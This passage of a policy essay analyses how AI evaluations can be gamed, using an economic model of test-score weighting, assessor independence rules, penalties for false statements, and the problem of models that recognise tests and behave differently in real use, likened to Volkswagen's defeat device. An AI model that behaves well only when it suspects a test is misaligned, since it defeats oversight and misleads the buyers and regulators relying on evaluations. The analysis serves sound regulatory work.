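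Applied to AI products, their model has suppliers that differ in both the true quality of their product and their ability to game a test. The buyer's rating depends on the test score multiplied by a weight, β. Suppliers gain more from gaming when β is larger, so the score is true quality plus β times gaming ability. A product one unit better than average gets only β units of extra rating, which is 1 − β too little. A supplier one unit better than average at gaming adds β to its score and an undeserved β² to its rating. If quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

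| Weight on the score | Credit withheld per unit of quality | Undeserved credit per unit of gaming ability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full trust) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Trusting the score completely is exactly as bad as ignoring it. A buyer who kept adjusting the weight to fit the latest data could settle at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. Reducing the weight further, to 0.59, cuts the error by another 9 per cent. Lowering it slightly from 0.68 barely increases the error on the existing scores, because the error is nearly flat around the best fit. But even that small reduction immediately reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative.

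The buyer will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.59. Once suppliers are gaming less, an analyst who studies the new scores will find that they justify a weight of 0.74. If the buyer adopts that weight, suppliers return to gaming. Competing buyers are especially likely to adopt it, since each gains from using the data fully and none of them alone has much effect on suppliers. A regulator or a shared purchasing rule has a better chance of keeping the weight at 0.59.

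In the model, gaming is useless to the buyer. If preparing for the test also improves the product, or if the buyer values the skill that gaming reveals, there is less reason to limit the weight on the score, and Frankel and Kartik show that the result can reverse. But where a score is very easy to manipulate, the best weight falls towards zero. A scheme that awards `satisfied` on one public benchmark gives that benchmark all the weight. It could instead count the benchmark for a third, take the rest from unseen questions and samples of real use, and write those shares into the rule so that nobody raises the benchmark's share after a year of good results.

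### What exists for AI

Some of these safeguards already exist for AI, but they are scattered. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so no developer can threaten its income. But it depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and a developer that disliked one report could be slower to share its next model. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. It needed OpenAI's agreement to the terms of its investigation into the July 2026 incident. Both bodies therefore risk losing access, rather than fees, if they displease a developer. Under Gujarat's reformed audit scheme, by contrast, plants had to use the auditor they were assigned.

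Most of the legal schemes let the company choose its assessor. Under New York's hiring law, the employer or the software's vendor picks and pays the bias auditor, who must have no other financial interest in either. The EU's AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Where it requires an outside assessor, mainly for some biometric systems, the provider can usually choose any that national authorities have approved. That assessor has strong rights of access, including to training data and, as a last resort, to the model. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for the most capable models, but excuses a company that can't find a qualified one. The Delve allegations, true or not, show what buyers have to worry about when a company chooses its own assessor.

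Penalties for false statements already exist. Under the AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or an approved assessor faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A Californian law passed in 2025 bars developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

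Neither provision fits the chatbot's code very well. The European one concerns answers to officials and assessors, not to purchasing programs, and the Californian one concerns catastrophes, not wrong advice about housing support. Other duties in the AI Act and ordinary consumer law may fill the gap, but regulators could also have used ordinary law against false P3P codes and didn't.

The size of the fine matters as well. If a false statement lets a company release a product early and earn an extra $20 million, a fine of $1 million won't deter it even if discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery is one in five, as for a single reading in Gujarat, the fine has to exceed $100 million. A fine of one per cent of turnover reaches that size only for companies with sales of at least $10 billion. For smaller companies, losing the right to sell the product is probably a stronger deterrent.

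### When the system can suspect the test

In all these precedents, the people involved could cheat, but the thing being measured could not change its behaviour to pass. The colleges in Gujarat could expose a false report because a chimney gives off the same smoke whoever measures it. With an AI model, two honest assessors who use tests the model can recognise may get the same good result and both be wrong about how it behaves in use. Assigned assessors and repeat measurements would still catch a supplier or an auditor who lies about the results, but they would not catch evaluation awareness. Close agreement between the two assessors could also make buyers more confident than they should be.

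Keeping the date of a test secret doesn't help if an AI system can tell from the questions that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software likewise detected tests without knowing when they were scheduled. The European road test worked better because its conditions were close to ordinary driving, so a car that ran clean only when it detected a test would have had to run clean much of the time. For AI, this means building tests from real tasks, with the usual tools, files and interruptions. This is feasible for a chatbot that answers questions but much harder for an agent, since a tester can't let an agent send real payments to find out whether it would.

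Frankel and Kartik's advice also applies less strongly here. Reducing a score's weight improves accuracy because suppliers game the score less when it counts for less. But a model's tendency to treat prompts as possible tests may come from its training, and won't necessarily weaken when a regulator reduces a benchmark's weight. The regulator should still discount a score that this tendency may have distorted, but has less reason to go below the weight that the data support.

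Fines fall on the developer, who may not know that the model behaves differently in use. A penalty for false statements can't apply to an honest mistake, and California's good-faith exception would probably protect a developer whose model had passed every test. A penalty for failing tests could make matters worse if the developer responds by training the model on the failed tests until it recognises them. Making the supplier responsible for harm the model causes in use avoids both problems. The proposed correction for cars would do the same for excess emissions.

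Assessors can also apply new tests to old records. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry applied statistical monitoring to the historical data on deaths and found that it would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that monitoring would have worked at the time, because Shipman seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, and could have kept the deaths below a known threshold. The data were informative because he didn't know that anyone would use them this way. An AI regulator that keeps logs can likewise search last year's conversations with a method invented this year, since the model's behaviour in those conversations could not have been adapted to it. The method would keep working only if developers kept it out of later training.

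Models also see the fewest signs of a test during ordinary use, so logs of that use are the best place to look for common errors such as bad advice to self-employed claimants. Sampling those logs is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. If a model does something ruinous once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including a case, and the harm in any case it includes has already happened. Finding such behaviour beforehand still requires staged situations designed to provoke it, which are the tests a model is most likely to recognise.
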